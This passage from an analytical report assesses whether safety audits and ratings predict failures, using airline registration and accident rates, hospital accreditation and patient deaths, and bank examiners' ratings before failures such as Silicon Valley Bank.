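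Dividing and multiplying the ratio of 2.6 by 1.75 gives a 95% range of about 1.5 to 4.5. One more accident at an unregistered airline would have raised the ratio only to 2.7, and one more at a registered airline would have lowered it only to 2.5. But the swings between 1.5 and 4.0 in the table could be largely due to chance.

From 2015 to 2024, registered airlines had 262 accidents in 265 million flights, and unregistered airlines had 228 in 106 million flights. The accident rate for unregistered airlines was 2.2 times the rate for registered ones, with a range of about 1.8 to 2.6, so chance cannot explain the gap.

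IATA's revisions to its data can change the comparison between registered and other airlines more than one extra accident would. IATA (2022) first reported that the 2021 accident rate of registered airlines was more than six times better than that of the others, but it was four times better by IATA's later figures. IATA first counted 26 accidents that year and later counted 30.

The gap in deaths is wider but varies much more from year to year. IATA's "fatality risk" weights each accident by the share of people on board who died, so a crash that kills half of them counts as 0.5. Over the same ten years, this risk was about five times as high at unregistered airlines as at registered ones. In 2022 it was 4.5 times as high, but it would have been about 15 times as high without a single crash that killed 132 people on a registered Chinese airline. All onboard deaths in 2021 and 2023 were on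 unregistered airlines, while all those in 2024 were on registered ones.

### What else differs between the two groups

Registered airlines may have fewer accidents because of where they fly. IATA's regional figures for 2019–2023 allow a rough adjustment for this. If unregistered airlines had matched the registered rate in each region, they would have had about 42 accidents. They had 89, which is 2.1 times as many. Before the adjustment, their accident rate was 2.5 times that of registered airlines.

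Most of the excess accidents among unregistered airlines happened in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and the former Soviet states, where these airlines had 52 accidents against an expected 12. Everywhere else, where they made 84% of their flights, they had 37 against an expected 30, a difference that could easily be chance. In Europe, unregistered airlines had a lower accident rate than registered ones (0.44 compared with 0.81). Singling out three regions after seeing the results exaggerates the contrast, but registration is clearly less informative about a European airline than about an African one.

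The type of aircraft matters too. In 2025 turboprops, which use propellers and often serve short routes, had 4.08 accidents per million flights, compared with 1.03 for jets. IATA says that unregistered airlines fly mainly turboprops, but its rates imply only about 3.7 million turboprop flights worldwide that year, less than half of the 8.2 million flights by unregistered airlines. Even so, if unregistered airlines had made all of those turboprop flights, and each type of aircraft had its average accident rate, unregistered airlines would have had about 2.4 accidents per million flights and registered airlines about 1.0. The difference in aircraft would then account for nearly the whole gap between the two groups.

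Aircraft type cannot fully explain why IATA members have a lower fatality risk than non-members, because members also fly turboprops and do so more safely. IATA's *Safety* (2024) reports that the risk on turboprops in 2019–2023 was 0.06 per million flights for members and 1.10 for non-members. On jets the difference was small, at 0.04 for members and 0.06 for non-members.

IATA membership may explain part of the gap between registered and unregistered airlines. IATA requires its members to register, and they include most of the world's large international airlines, which can afford simulators, specialist safety staff and newer aircraft. Subtracting members' figures from those for all registered airlines gives a rough estimate for registered non-members. From 2015 to 2024, members had about 0.9 accidents per million flights, registered non-members 1.5 and unregistered airlines 2.1. The estimate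 assumes that every member was registered throughout. If it is roughly right, registered non-members had a lower accident rate than unregistered airlines, but the difference was much smaller than that between all registered airlines and unregistered ones.

Old aircraft, poor airports and weak national regulators could each widen the gap. Five of the 15 turboprop accidents in 2025 involved Soviet-era Antonovs, and airport facilities contributed to 16% of all accidents that year. IATA's headline comparison does not adjust for any of these factors, and independent studies that do are hard to find.

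### Audits of regulators, ramp inspections and bans

ICAO audits national regulators rather than airlines, and scores each country on how far it has implemented international safety standards. IATA (2023) reports that 28 African countries, or 61%, had a score of at least 60% at the end of 2022. Five years earlier, the number was 26, according to Security Magazine. Africa has the highest accident rate of any region, as one would expect if weak regulators allow more accidents. But Africa differs from other regions in many ways, so a proper test would compare scores and accident rates across individual countries.

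A country's score also does not show which of its airlines are safer. In Africa from 2019 to 2023, registered airlines had 8 accidents in 2.5 million flights, and unregistered airlines had 25 in 2.1 million. The register therefore adds information in a region where many regulators score poorly. Some of the difference may still reflect differences between countries, if airlines with stronger regulators are more likely to register.

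In Europe, government inspectors also carry out ramp inspections, in which they examine a foreign aircraft on the ground between flights. They check documents and equipment and look for visible damage, so they see the condition of an aircraft in daily use, but they learn much less about how the airline trains pilots or plans maintenance. The European Union uses these inspections, among other evidence, to decide which airlines to ban from its airspace.

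Banned airlines can keep flying elsewhere, so researchers could compare their later accidents with those of similar airlines. They would have to exclude accidents from before the ban, since those may have prompted it. They would also need to separate bans on individual airlines from bans on every airline in a country, which are mainly a judgement on the country's regulator.

### Fatal accidents at registered airlines

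All 244 people who died on board in 2024 were on registered airlines, including 179 on a Jeju Air flight in South Korea. The aircraft landed with its wheels up, ran off the runway and hit a concrete structure that supported landing antennas. IATA says rigid obstacles near runways probably turned several survivable accidents into fatal ones. An airline's audit covers how it prepares its pilots for emergencies, but not what an airport builds beyond its runway.

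Another 62 people died when a turboprop operated by the Brazilian airline Passaredo crashed. IATA classes the accident as a loss of control in flight, a danger that pilot training is meant to reduce. Auditors can check that an airline provides this training, but they cannot check how a crew will react when an aircraft stalls.

For many accidents, nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the audit covered what failed. Investigators had published final reports on only 63% of the accidents from 2019 to 2023, and on 13% of those from 2024.

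As with the disasters at highly rated South African mines, these accidents are weak evidence against the audit, because registered airlines operate about four fifths of all flights.

### Does the audit make airlines safer?

An insurer who knows only whether an airline is registered could reasonably assume that an unregistered airline has about twice the accident rate per flight of a registered one. If the insurer already knows that the airline flies jets in Europe, knowing whether it is registered does little to improve the estimate.

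IATA goes further and says the audit "is demonstrated to improve safety performance", but its early figures suggest a large selection effect. In 2005, when few airlines had been through the audit, registered airlines had 1.41 accidents per million flights and others had 4.50. The register then grew quickly as registration became compulsory for IATA members. By 2007, registered airlines were making more than twice as many flights as in 2005 and their accident rate had doubled to 2.83, while the rate at unregistered airlines had fallen slightly. This would be expected if the safest airlines had joined first, although one bad year may exaggerate the change.

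Between 2005–2009 and 2020–2024, accident rates fell by 58% at registered airlines and by 50% at unregistered ones. Much of the improvement must therefore have causes other than the audit, such as better aircraft. The audit may still have helped, but the difference of eight percentage points is not a reliable measure of its effect, because airlines moved between the groups over those years.

A difference-in-differences study of airlines before and after they first registered would be a better test. IATA could also use its confidential audit results to check whether registered airlines with more breaches, or lower maturity, go on to have more accidents. This check would need many years of data, because there are only about 30 accidents a year among 449 airlines. Studying precursor events would be faster, and 174 registered airlines already share flight or incident data with IATA.

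## Hospital accreditation and patient deaths

Deaths after a hospital admission are much more common than airline accidents, so researchers can test hospital audits with far less data. About one in ten older Americans who enter hospital with a common illness dies within 30 days, according to *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018). If hospitals that failed an audit had this death rate and hospitals that passed had half of it, about 450 patients in each group would produce the 68 deaths needed to detect the difference. The same test for a rare industrial accident takes hundreds of thousands of site-years. In practice, researchers also need many hospitals, because patients in one hospital share its staff and equipment.

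Hospital records also list patients' ages and illnesses, so researchers can adjust for some hospitals treating sicker people. Public insurance records show who died whether or not the hospital passed its audit, so a hospital can't protect its rating by leaving deaths out. However, most of these patients probably die of their illness rather than a mistake, and they die one at a time, so death rates can show whether auditors recognise good everyday care but not whether they would notice a coming disaster.

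### What an accreditation survey covers

American hospitals must pass a review to receive payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that covers people over 65. About three quarters pay a private organisation to accredit them, and state agencies inspect the rest. The Joint Commission has more than 80% of the private accreditation market.

Joint Commission surveyors arrive unannounced every 18 to 36 months, stay for about a week, and follow individual patients' care from one department to the next. Miller writes in *Under Scrutiny*, a Harvard Medical School article, that they watch how carefully staff wash their hands, manage medicines and keep notes. Hospitals that do badly can lose their accreditation. Lam and colleagues point out that surveyors still focus more on a hospital's structure and procedures than on how its patients fare. Accreditors also advise hospitals on preparing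 for the visit.

### Private accreditation compared with state inspection

Lam and colleagues compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had reviewed. They used Medicare records of 4.2 million admissions in 2014 for 15 common illnesses and six operations. They adjusted for patients' age, sex, poverty and other illnesses, and each hospital's size, location, ownership and teaching status. The table shows the adjusted results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

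| Outcome | Accredited | State-reviewed | Difference at accredited hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, illnesses | 10.2% | 10.6% | 0.4 points lower (0.1 to 0.8 lower) |
| Deaths within 30 days, operations | 2.4% | 2.4% | None (0.3 lower to 0.3 higher) |
| Readmissions within 30 days, illnesses | 22.4% | 23.2% | 0.8 points lower (0.4 to 1.3 lower) |
| Readmissions within 30 days, operations | 15.9% | 15.6% | 0.3 points higher (1.2 lower to 1.6 higher) |
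| Patients' rating, out of 5 stars | 3.2 | 3.4 | 0.2 stars lower (0.1 to 0.3 lower) |

The researchers concluded that accreditation "is not associated with lower mortality", which is slightly stronger than their data support. Because they tested four main outcomes, they set a strict threshold for significance, and the difference in deaths from illness narrowly missed it. The best estimate is still that accredited hospitals had about 4% fewer such deaths, with a plausible range of about 1% to 8%. Unlike the small studies of mines and chemical sites, this one is large enough to rule out a big difference.

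Every hospital in the study had passed either a private or a public review, so the comparison can't show how much more dangerous a hospital that failed both would be. It shows only that knowing whether a hospital's inspectors were private or public helps very little in predicting patient safety once its size, location and teaching role are known.

Pellegrini defends accreditation in a personal column, the American College of Surgeons' *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus* (2019). He argues that the accredited and state-reviewed hospitals are too different to compare, since 93% of the state-reviewed hospitals had fewer than 100 beds and none was a major teaching hospital. Large hospitals treat the most severely ill patients, and insurance claims don't record how ill a patient is. Small hospitals also rarely perform four of the six operations, so the surgical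 result depends mostly on hip replacements. The Joint Commission's formal response, by its chief executive Mark Chassin and his colleague David Baker, makes similar points, according to PSQH's *Biased Against Accredited Hospitals?*.

The objection about severity has some merit. If the sickest patients go to large accredited hospitals, the study understates their performance. But Lam and colleagues expected a bias in the other direction, because hospitals with more money are more likely to seek accreditation. Pellegrini also weakens his own case by applying the 0.4-point difference to more than 3 million patients and crediting accredited hospitals with 12,000 fewer deaths. If the groups are too different to compare, that figure is not evidence that accreditation saves lives.

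Comparing hospitals that use different accreditors avoids much of the problem with size. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026) covered 1,043 American hospitals with at least 250 beds, 946 accredited by the Joint Commission and 97 by DNV, which also certified Transocean's safety management. DNV visits every year and requires hospitals to meet ISO 9001, so its method is quite different from the Joint Commission's. Yet 23 of 24 outcome measures showed no significant difference. The exception was deaths from heart failure, at 11.1% for the Joint Commission's hospitals and 11.7% for DNV's, but chance alone would produce about one such result in 24 tests. The two methods may be equally good at keeping patients safe, or neither may have much effect.

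### Whether accreditation reduces deaths

Defenders of accreditation often cite the number of favourable studies. Pellegrini reports that the Joint Commission reviewed 170 published articles and classed 135 as favourable and four as negative. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, is more useful because it separates the 24 studies of patients' clinical outcomes from the rest. Fifteen found a benefit, five found none, and no study found an overall harm. These counts don't show how large the benefit was, and they can make accreditation look more effective than it is if researchers publish disappointing results less often.

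Many favourable studies also measure things that accreditors ask hospitals to do. For example, *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011), written largely by Joint Commission staff, compared how well hospitals followed recommended treatment for common diseases. According to Lam and colleagues, accredited hospitals did marginally better. This benefits patients only if the recommended treatment improves their health.

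Research from outside the United States gives mixed results. *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals* found that heart attack patients in South Korea were somewhat less likely to die at accredited hospitals, although those hospitals admitted sicker patients. *Impact of joint commission international accreditation on occupational health and patient safety*, a 2025 review, describes four studies in which medication errors fell or prescribing improved. It also describes a comparison from Jordan in which fewer patients returned to intensive care within a day at accredited hospitals, but only two accredited hospitals took part.

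*Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* (Gutiérrez, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) provides the least favourable evidence. It followed public hospitals from 2000 to 2017, by which time 542 of 962 were accredited. Neither of its two statistical methods showed a consistent improvement. One method showed deaths at health ministry hospitals rising by 1.28 per 1,000 discharges after accreditation, but the other showed no significant change. The study is therefore stronger evidence that accreditation failed to help than that it did harm.

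In the Mexican scheme, accreditation was partly a licence to treat patients under a public insurance programme, so state governments wanted their hospitals to pass. Interviews in earlier research suggest that some hospitals may have met the criteria by borrowing equipment or staff from one another. An auditor could easily miss this when visiting one hospital at a time, but could catch it by comparing equipment serial numbers across several hospitals.

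### Deaths in the week of a surprise visit

Surveyors may also see a hospital at its best. HealthExec's *Mortality improves during surprise Joint Commission inspections* describes a 2017 JAMA Internal Medicine study that tested this. Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena compared Medicare patients admitted during a Joint Commission survey with those admitted to the same hospital in the three weeks before and after it. The study covered 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012.

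This is a natural experiment, in which events outside the researchers' control divided patients almost at random. Surveyors' visits don't affect when people have heart attacks, so patients admitted during the week of a visit should be as ill as those admitted a fortnight earlier, and the records showed that they were similar. The study also compares each hospital with itself, so differences in size and wealth between hospitals, which complicate the study by Lam and colleagues, can't explain the result.

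Healthcare Dive reports that 7.03% of patients died within 30 days in survey weeks, compared with 7.21% in other weeks. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points (range 0.01 to 0.22). Across the 245,000 patients admitted in survey weeks, that is about 290 fewer deaths, though the true number could be from about 25 to 540. The researchers also shuffled the survey dates at random 1,000 times, and the real fall in deaths was larger than 99.5% of the resulting changes.

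The death rate fell more at major teaching hospitals, where it was nearly 6% lower in survey weeks. Healthcare Dive says that the same vigilance all year could prevent 3,600 deaths at large teaching hospitals. Given the study's margin of error, the figure could be anywhere from about 300 to about 7,000.

Miller reports that the improvement soon faded and that hospital-acquired infections, which surveyors try to prevent, did not decline. The researchers think staff were more alert in general when they knew someone was watching.

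If so, a survey is a biased sample of ordinary practice. Surveyors would overrate hospitals but could still rank them correctly if all improved by the same amount. The result for teaching hospitals suggests that some improve more than others, although the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. A survey may then partly measure how much staff improve when they are being watched. The average change in deaths was small, but staff can probably improve hand-washing and note-keeping for a week much more than they can reduce deaths.

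The Joint Commission replied that hospitals should examine what they do differently during a survey and do it all year, a policy it calls "continuous readiness", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient mortality drops during inspections*. The advice is sensible, but it suggests that survey weeks are not typical of the rest of the year.

Surveying hospitals without notice may not help much. In a Danish trial, researchers randomly assigned hospitals to announced or unannounced surveys. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, the two groups did equally well on the performance indicators. Perhaps the hospitals that had notice did little extra to prepare, or perhaps the indicators covered policies and routines that staff can't change in a few weeks.

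### Internal audits in Dutch hospitals

Hospitals also audit themselves. Van Gelderen (2017) surveyed all 89 Dutch hospitals, and all but one of those that replied had internal audits. Two thirds audited each department only once every four years. Teams of nurses, managers and doctors from other departments read documents, interviewed staff and visited the department.

Hospital directors considered these audits effective, but the study did not compare them with patient deaths or injuries. In interviews, auditors often picked up what van Gelderen calls soft signals, such as poor cooperation between colleagues or an unsafe culture. The written reports tended to leave these out. A director who reads only the report may therefore know less than the auditors do, much as BP's executives saw combined figures that hid the problems at Texas City.

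In *Effects of auditing patient safety in hospital care*, Hanskamp-Sebregts, Zegers and colleagues (2013) noted that hospital audits were widespread but little was known about their effect on patients. They planned to search patients' records for avoidable harm before and after audits in eight departments of one Dutch university hospital. Avoidable harm is a better measure than directors' opinions, but the design had no unaudited departments for comparison, so a fall in harm could have had many other causes.

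*Understanding how and why audits work* (Hut-Mossel, Ahaus and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 85 papers on hospital audits of all kinds. It concluded that audits imposed from outside raise interest in improvement at first, but that progress levels off after a few years. Audits that clinicians start themselves are more likely to bring lasting change.

### Radboud and Stafford

Radboud university hospital in Nijmegen, which Hanskamp-Sebregts and colleagues studied, introduced its audits to gain accreditation. It was first accredited in 2002 and again in 2006, the year a scandal broke over deaths after heart surgery. *Effects of auditing patient safety in hospital care* describes the accreditation as a formal test of the preconditions for good care. After the scandal, the hospital's auditors began to look more at professional practice, leadership, teamwork and patient safety outcomes. An assessor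 who had compared the surgeons' death rate with those of other Dutch hospitals would have been much more likely to see the problem than one who checked preconditions.

Concerns about death rates at Stafford, an English hospital notorious for neglecting its patients, led to an investigation by the Healthcare Commission, the regulator at the time, and later to an independent inquiry. Most of the people who came forward to the inquiry criticised the hospital. But *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance* points out that Stafford was not an outlier in the survey of patients that all English hospitals carry out. An assessor who relied on that survey would have missed the scandal. The criticism and the survey result could both be accurate, because people with a serious complaint are more likely to come forward to an inquiry, while a survey averages their answers with those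 of many satisfied patients.

The article nevertheless opposes using death rates to choose which hospitals to investigate, because a high rate may reflect sicker patients, an investigation is itself a punishment, and investigators who expect to find faults usually do. These are good reasons not to treat a high death rate as proof of bad care, but they are weaker reasons to ignore it.

### How far survey results separate hospitals

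Danish researchers tested survey results more directly than those in the United States by comparing hospitals according to how fully they met the standards. The national programme covered public hospitals, so the comparison did not depend on which ones chose to apply. Aarhus University's *Lower mortality in hospitals with high level of accreditation compliance* covers 276,000 patients admitted between 2009 and 2012 and reports 17% lower mortality at fully accredited hospitals than at partially accredited ones.

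*Consecutive cycles of hospital accreditation*, by Falstie-Jensen, Bogh and Johnsen, found the same pattern in the next round. From 2012 to 2015, patients died more often and stayed longer at hospitals that had complied poorly in both rounds. One possible reason is that patients at fully accredited hospitals were more likely to receive the care that clinical guidelines recommend. *Compliance with accreditation and recommended hospital care* found that their odds of receiving it were about 20% higher, though the true figure could be as low as 1%.

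Better care may not explain the whole difference in deaths. For every 100 deaths at partially accredited hospitals, fully accredited hospitals would have had 83 among similar patients. Better care could account for all 17 fewer deaths only if at least 17 of the 100 were preventable. If fewer were preventable, some of the difference must come from chance or from unmeasured differences between patients.

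A Danish patient could still reasonably prefer a fully accredited hospital, and an insurer could expect somewhat fewer deaths there. The difference is much smaller than the twofold gap between registered and unregistered airlines. In the United States, where hospitals are compared only by type of review, it is about 4%. Lam and colleagues note that death rates vary widely among accredited hospitals, so factors other than accreditation status must explain most of the difference between safe and dangerous hospitals.

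## Bank ratings and company audits before financial failures

Researchers can use bank failures, but not patient deaths, to test whether auditors notice when a whole organisation is about to collapse. In the United States, 489 banks failed between 2008 and 2013, and government examiners had rated them beforehand. This gives researchers enough cases to count how many failing banks had bad ratings and how many banks with bad ratings survived.

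Bank failures should also be easier to predict than refinery explosions. A bank usually fails because it loses money on loans over several years, and it must publish its accounts every quarter. If examiners struggle to predict bank failures, safety auditors probably have more difficulty predicting explosions.

### How examiners rate a bank

The rating system is called CAMELS, after the six things that examiners assess: capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Capital absorbs losses, and liquidity is the ability to pay depositors who want their money back. Each component and the bank as a whole get a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Examiners set the overall rating by judgement rather than by averaging the six, according to the FDIC's *Bank Supervision*, a chapter in a history of the 2008–2013 crisis. The FDIC, the federal agency that insures bank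 deposits, calls banks rated 4 or 5 "problem banks".

Federal or state examiners normally visit every 12 or 18 months, and the ratings are confidential. Since 1996, examiners have had explicit instructions to consider a bank's risk management as well as its current finances, so a profitable bank with weak controls can get a 3.

Only the management component of a bank rating resembles a management-system audit. Much of the rest depends on past losses, just as South African star ratings depended partly on past injuries.

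### Ratings before failure

The best figures come from *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025), which uses confidential ratings from more than 200,000 examinations between 2000 and 2023. About 550 of the roughly 10,000 banks in the data failed. The table shows how ratings were distributed.

| Rating | Surviving banks | Failing banks, last five years | Failing banks, last year |
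|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 6% | 1% |
| 2 | 57% | 46% | 6% |
| 3 | 7% | 12% | 6% |
| 4 | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| 5 | 1% | 24% | 70% |

Examiners gave poor ratings of 4 or 5 to about 87% of failing banks in their last year, but to only about 3% of surviving banks. A bank rated 1 or 2 had about a thirteenth of the average risk of failing within a year. None of the audits of mines, factories, airlines or hospitals predicted safety outcomes nearly as well.

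The ratings were much less informative more than a year before failure. If each of the five years contributed about equally to the table, roughly 63% of the ratings that failing banks held between one and five years before they failed were 1 or 2. Since 89% of all ratings are 1 or 2, a bank with one of these ratings was only about 30% less likely than the average bank to fail in that period.

The figures from just before the crisis are worse. At the end of 2006, only 50 of 8,681 banks were on the FDIC's problem list, the lowest share for any year since at least 1980. Even if all 50 had failed between 2008 and 2013, they would have made up only about a tenth of the bank failures in that period.

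In the last year before failure, only 7% of failing banks' ratings were good (1 or 2). *It's Time to Kill CAMELS*, an opinion article in American Banker, is therefore wrong to claim that almost all failed banks had good ratings until near the end. Its complaint is fair for the earlier years, when managers still had time to change course.

Two features of banking make the one-year figures look better than they would if the ratings were pure forecasts. Examiners visited failing banks about every 177 days in their last year, compared with 415 days for banks in general, so the worst banks had the most recent ratings. More importantly, supervisors usually decide when a bank closes. Correia and colleagues say that these decisions typically rest on a bank's recorded capital, which examiners influence by making troubled banks recognise losses. A rating of 5 therefore partly predicts the regulators'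 own decisions, whereas safety auditors do not decide when an accident happens.

A natural experiment shows how much examiners can affect whether a bank fails. Some banks alternated between federal examiners, who tend to be stricter, and state examiners, so timing partly determined which kind a bank had when the 2008 crisis began. Banks with stricter examiners were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail during the crisis, against an average failure rate of 3.4%. Some banks survived under lenient examiners with finances that stricter ones would have considered bad enough for closure.

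### The largest failures

The count treats every bank equally, and most American banks are small. Supervisors did worse with some of the largest failures. IndyMac, a Californian mortgage lender with $32 billion in assets, failed in July 2008 and cost the insurance fund more than any earlier bank failure. Supervisors had rated it favourably until mid-2007, and the FDIC's own analysts had seen at worst a somewhat elevated risk.

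Washington Mutual, with $307 billion in assets, failed in September 2008. According to the FDIC's inspector general, the bank's main regulator rated it satisfactory until it began making large losses in 2008, although supervisors had already found weak management, poor lending standards and inadequate risk controls. The regulator did not use its formal powers to make the bank fix these problems.

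The FDIC had an examiner assigned to Washington Mutual and asked several times to send more people, but the bank's main regulator refused. An agreement between the agencies required the FDIC to show that a bank was high-risk before getting fuller access, but the FDIC needed that access to find out. The agencies changed the agreement in 2010.

### False alarms and rescued banks

Between January 2008 and March 2017, 1,783 banks spent time on the problem list:

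| Outcome by March 2017 | Banks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered and left the list | 854 | 48% |
| Failed | 523 | 29% |
| Merged without FDIC help | 294 | 16% |
| Still on the list | 112 | 6% |

More than half of the warnings were false alarms by a strict count, because those banks recovered or merged. The FDIC sees these outcomes as a success for supervision. It reports that nearly two thirds of its informal agreements with 1,441 banks rated 3 prevented a further downgrade. But some of those banks would have recovered anyway, especially as the economy improved, and the FDIC does not compare them with similar banks that had no agreement. The false-alarm count can therefore include both mistaken warnings and warnings that led to effective action, as it can when chemical plants repair faults after a bad audit.

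Over a shorter horizon, even more of the warnings look like false alarms. There were 702 problem banks at the end of 2009, and 157 banks failed in 2010, so at least 78% of the banks on the list survived the following year. The list is still useful. Using data from 2000 to 2023, Correia and colleagues found that a bank rated 5 had a 30% chance of failing within three years and a bank rated 4 had a 6% chance, while banks rated 1 or 2 had almost none.

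### Ratings against public accounts

Examiners' visits add little to a forecast of bank failures if a statistical model can predict them equally well from published accounts. Cole and Gunther (1995) tested whether a model could do this in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, when the rating system had only five components. Their model used seven figures from each bank's accounts, including its capital, overdue loans, income and large deposits, which depositors tend to withdraw quickly. They fitted the model to accounts from the end of 1985 and the failures that followed, then applied it to accounts from the end of 1987 and counted failures over the two years from April 1988.

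Of the 9,880 banks in the test, 244 failed. The researchers ranked the banks once by rating and once by the model's estimate of risk, then counted the failures among the worst 10% on each ranking. A random 10% of the banks would include, on average, 10% of the failures.

| Ratings included | Banks | Failures found by ratings | Failures found by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the latest quarter only | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
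| From the latest two quarters | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| From the latest three quarters | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| From the latest four quarters | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| All ratings | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |
| Only those more than a year old | 2,008 | 59% | 95% |

Fresh bank ratings did slightly better than the model but lost that advantage within about six months. After a year, the model was far better. The result for fresh ratings is less impressive than it seems, because examiners often make a bank correct its accounts, which also improves the model's forecast.

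Both methods gave many false alarms. Each singled out the worst 10% of the 9,880 banks, or 988 banks. About 181 of the banks picked by the ratings failed, as did about 215 of those picked by the model, so around four in five banks in either group survived the two years. Cole and Gunther also point out that the ratings were meant to describe a bank's general condition, not its probability of failure. Five levels are a coarse scale for ranking thousands of banks.

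Congress has since required more frequent examinations, but Correia and colleagues found a similar pattern in the newer data. They measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen failing bank looks riskier than a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing would score 0.50, and a perfect forecast would score 1.00. They tested each forecast using only information available at the time.

| Failure happens | Ratings | Public accounts | Both together |
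|---|---|---|---|
| Within one year | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| In two to three years | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| In four to five years | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Even with a score of 0.96, most flagged banks can be false alarms because bank failures are rare. At one possible threshold, the ratings flag nearly 90% of banks that fail within a year and about 5% of those that don't. About 0.3% of banks fail in an average year, so only about 5% of the flagged banks would fail within the year.

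The main risk missing from the ratings was fast loan growth. A bank can lend faster by accepting weaker borrowers, and its accounts look excellent until those borrowers stop paying. The banks whose lending had grown fastest over three years were the most likely to fail within five, yet their ratings were only slightly worse than other banks'. Correia and colleagues suggest that supervisors may have underestimated the danger, as investors did, or been reluctant to restrict a bank that was still profitable.

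A single public number, a bank's land and construction lending relative to its capital, could have helped identify which well-rated banks were at risk. The FDIC grouped banks rated 1 or 2 at the end of 2006 by this ratio. In the tenth of banks with the highest ratios, 22% failed within five years, and another 53% were downgraded to 3 or worse. In the tenth with the lowest, under 2% failed or were downgraded to 5.

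Public accounts predicted bank failures long before the ratings existed. A companion paper, Correia, Luck and Verner's *Failing Banks* (2025), covers most American commercial banks from 1863 to 2024. The banks that failed typically had growing losses, shrinking capital and more expensive funding.

Replacing examiners with a model would still be a mistake. In the quarter after an examination, a bank within a year of failure had a 30% chance of revising its reported capital downwards and a 2% chance of revising it upwards. The model was almost as accurate when it used the accounts as first filed, but banks may file more honest accounts because they expect an examiner to check them. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of conference slides, notes that examiners also learn things that the accounts leave out. Combining ratings with accounts gave the most accurate forecasts beyond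 the first year.

### What the management rating adds

There is only weak evidence that the management rating gives the earliest warning, though in theory it should, because poor lending controls come before bad loans and bad loans come before losses. Correia and colleagues report that all the component ratings worsened as banks approached failure, but that downgrades were most common for capital, assets and earnings. Cornerstone Research's *Characteristics of FDIC Lawsuits* (2012) covers failed banks whose directors or officers the FDIC later sued. Even at these banks, management ratings apparently did not worsen until one or two years before failure. An examiner who sees large losses will naturally think less of the managers, so the management rating may often have worsened only after the finances did.

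Yet examiners had often noticed the underlying problems. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Summary Analysis of Failed Bank Reviews* (2011) examined 20 failures in depth. Sixteen of the banks had significant weaknesses in risk management and internal controls. Examiners had often identified the main risks but did not act strongly enough until it was too late. The FDIC says its own examiners also wrote about the risks in their reports but gave more weight to the banks' apparently strong finances when choosing a rating.

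In 2007, examiners warned about fast-growing property lending at Barnes Banking Company in Utah in a weakening market. The bank's directors acknowledged that the market was deteriorating but voted to raise the limits on such lending. Losses on these loans later used up the bank's capital, and it failed.

That count covers only failures, but the inspector general also looked at survivors when examining property lending. Of the 25 Federal Reserve-supervised state banks with the most commercial property loans relative to capital in 2007, only seven had failed. Heavy commercial property lending was therefore a poor sign of failure by itself, although land and construction loans were more closely linked to failure.

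Governance may help explain why some banks with heavy construction lending survived. The FDIC's inspector general studied banks that remained in satisfactory condition in 2011 despite such lending, and found that effective governance made a good outcome more likely. The FDIC goes further, judging from experience that strong governance is the most important determinant of a bank's long-term viability. To test this, researchers would need to compare the management ratings of banks with similar financial accounts, several years before any of them failed.

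To act on such ratings, supervisors would also have to intervene while a bank still looks healthy. The law requires them to act when capital falls below set levels, but capital falls late in a bank's decline. On average, only 20% of failing banks were critically short of capital during their last year, and about 57% during their last quarter. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2011 that every bank that had come under these rules since 2008 and then failed still cost the insurance fund money.

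### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly once they heard of trouble. They took out $42 billion in a single day.

The bank's overall rating was 2, or satisfactory. The Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision, published in April 2023, shows that examiners knew much more than this rating suggested:

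- **Late 2021:** they issued six findings about how the bank managed liquidity, including weaknesses in its stress tests and its plans for raising cash in an emergency.
- **May 2022:** they issued three more, about ineffective oversight by directors, weak risk management and poor internal audit.
- **August 2022:** they lowered the bank's management rating to 3 and rated governance at its parent company deficient. They also began work on an informal agreement that would require improvements.
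- **November 2022:** they issued a finding about how the bank managed interest-rate risk.

When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors had still not issued the agreement they began drafting in August, and they were planning to downgrade the bank's rating for interest-rate risk. The review concluded that supervisors had not fully understood the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and had not made it quickly fix the ones they found.

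Silicon Valley Bank's failure therefore counts as missed if a researcher uses the overall rating, but as predicted if the researcher uses the management rating or the number of open findings. Other banks also had open findings and a management rating of 3, though, and most of them did not fail in spring 2023. The result for Texas City also depends on the source used, because the auditors' reports were much more worrying than managers' accounts of them.

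In November 2025, the Federal Reserve reduced the consequences of a bad governance rating for large bank holding companies. It rates these companies on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. Previously, a company with any deficient rating lost its "well managed" status, and this limited its ability to expand. A company can now keep that status with one rating at the milder of the two deficient levels. Supporters argued that the old rule made financially strong companies look badly managed. Seven months before Silicon Valley Bank failed, its parent had one rating at the milder deficient level, for governance. Under the new rule, it would have counted as well managed on those ratings alone.

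The FDIC and another federal bank regulator proposed a related change in October 2025. Examiners would focus formal criticism on problems that could materially harm a bank's finances and on actual violations of law. Bank managers might then pay more attention to the most serious findings, since 31 findings are hard to rank by importance. But examiners might also hold back criticism of poor controls until losses appear, which was already a weakness of the ratings before 2008.

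### What Arthur Andersen attested at Enron

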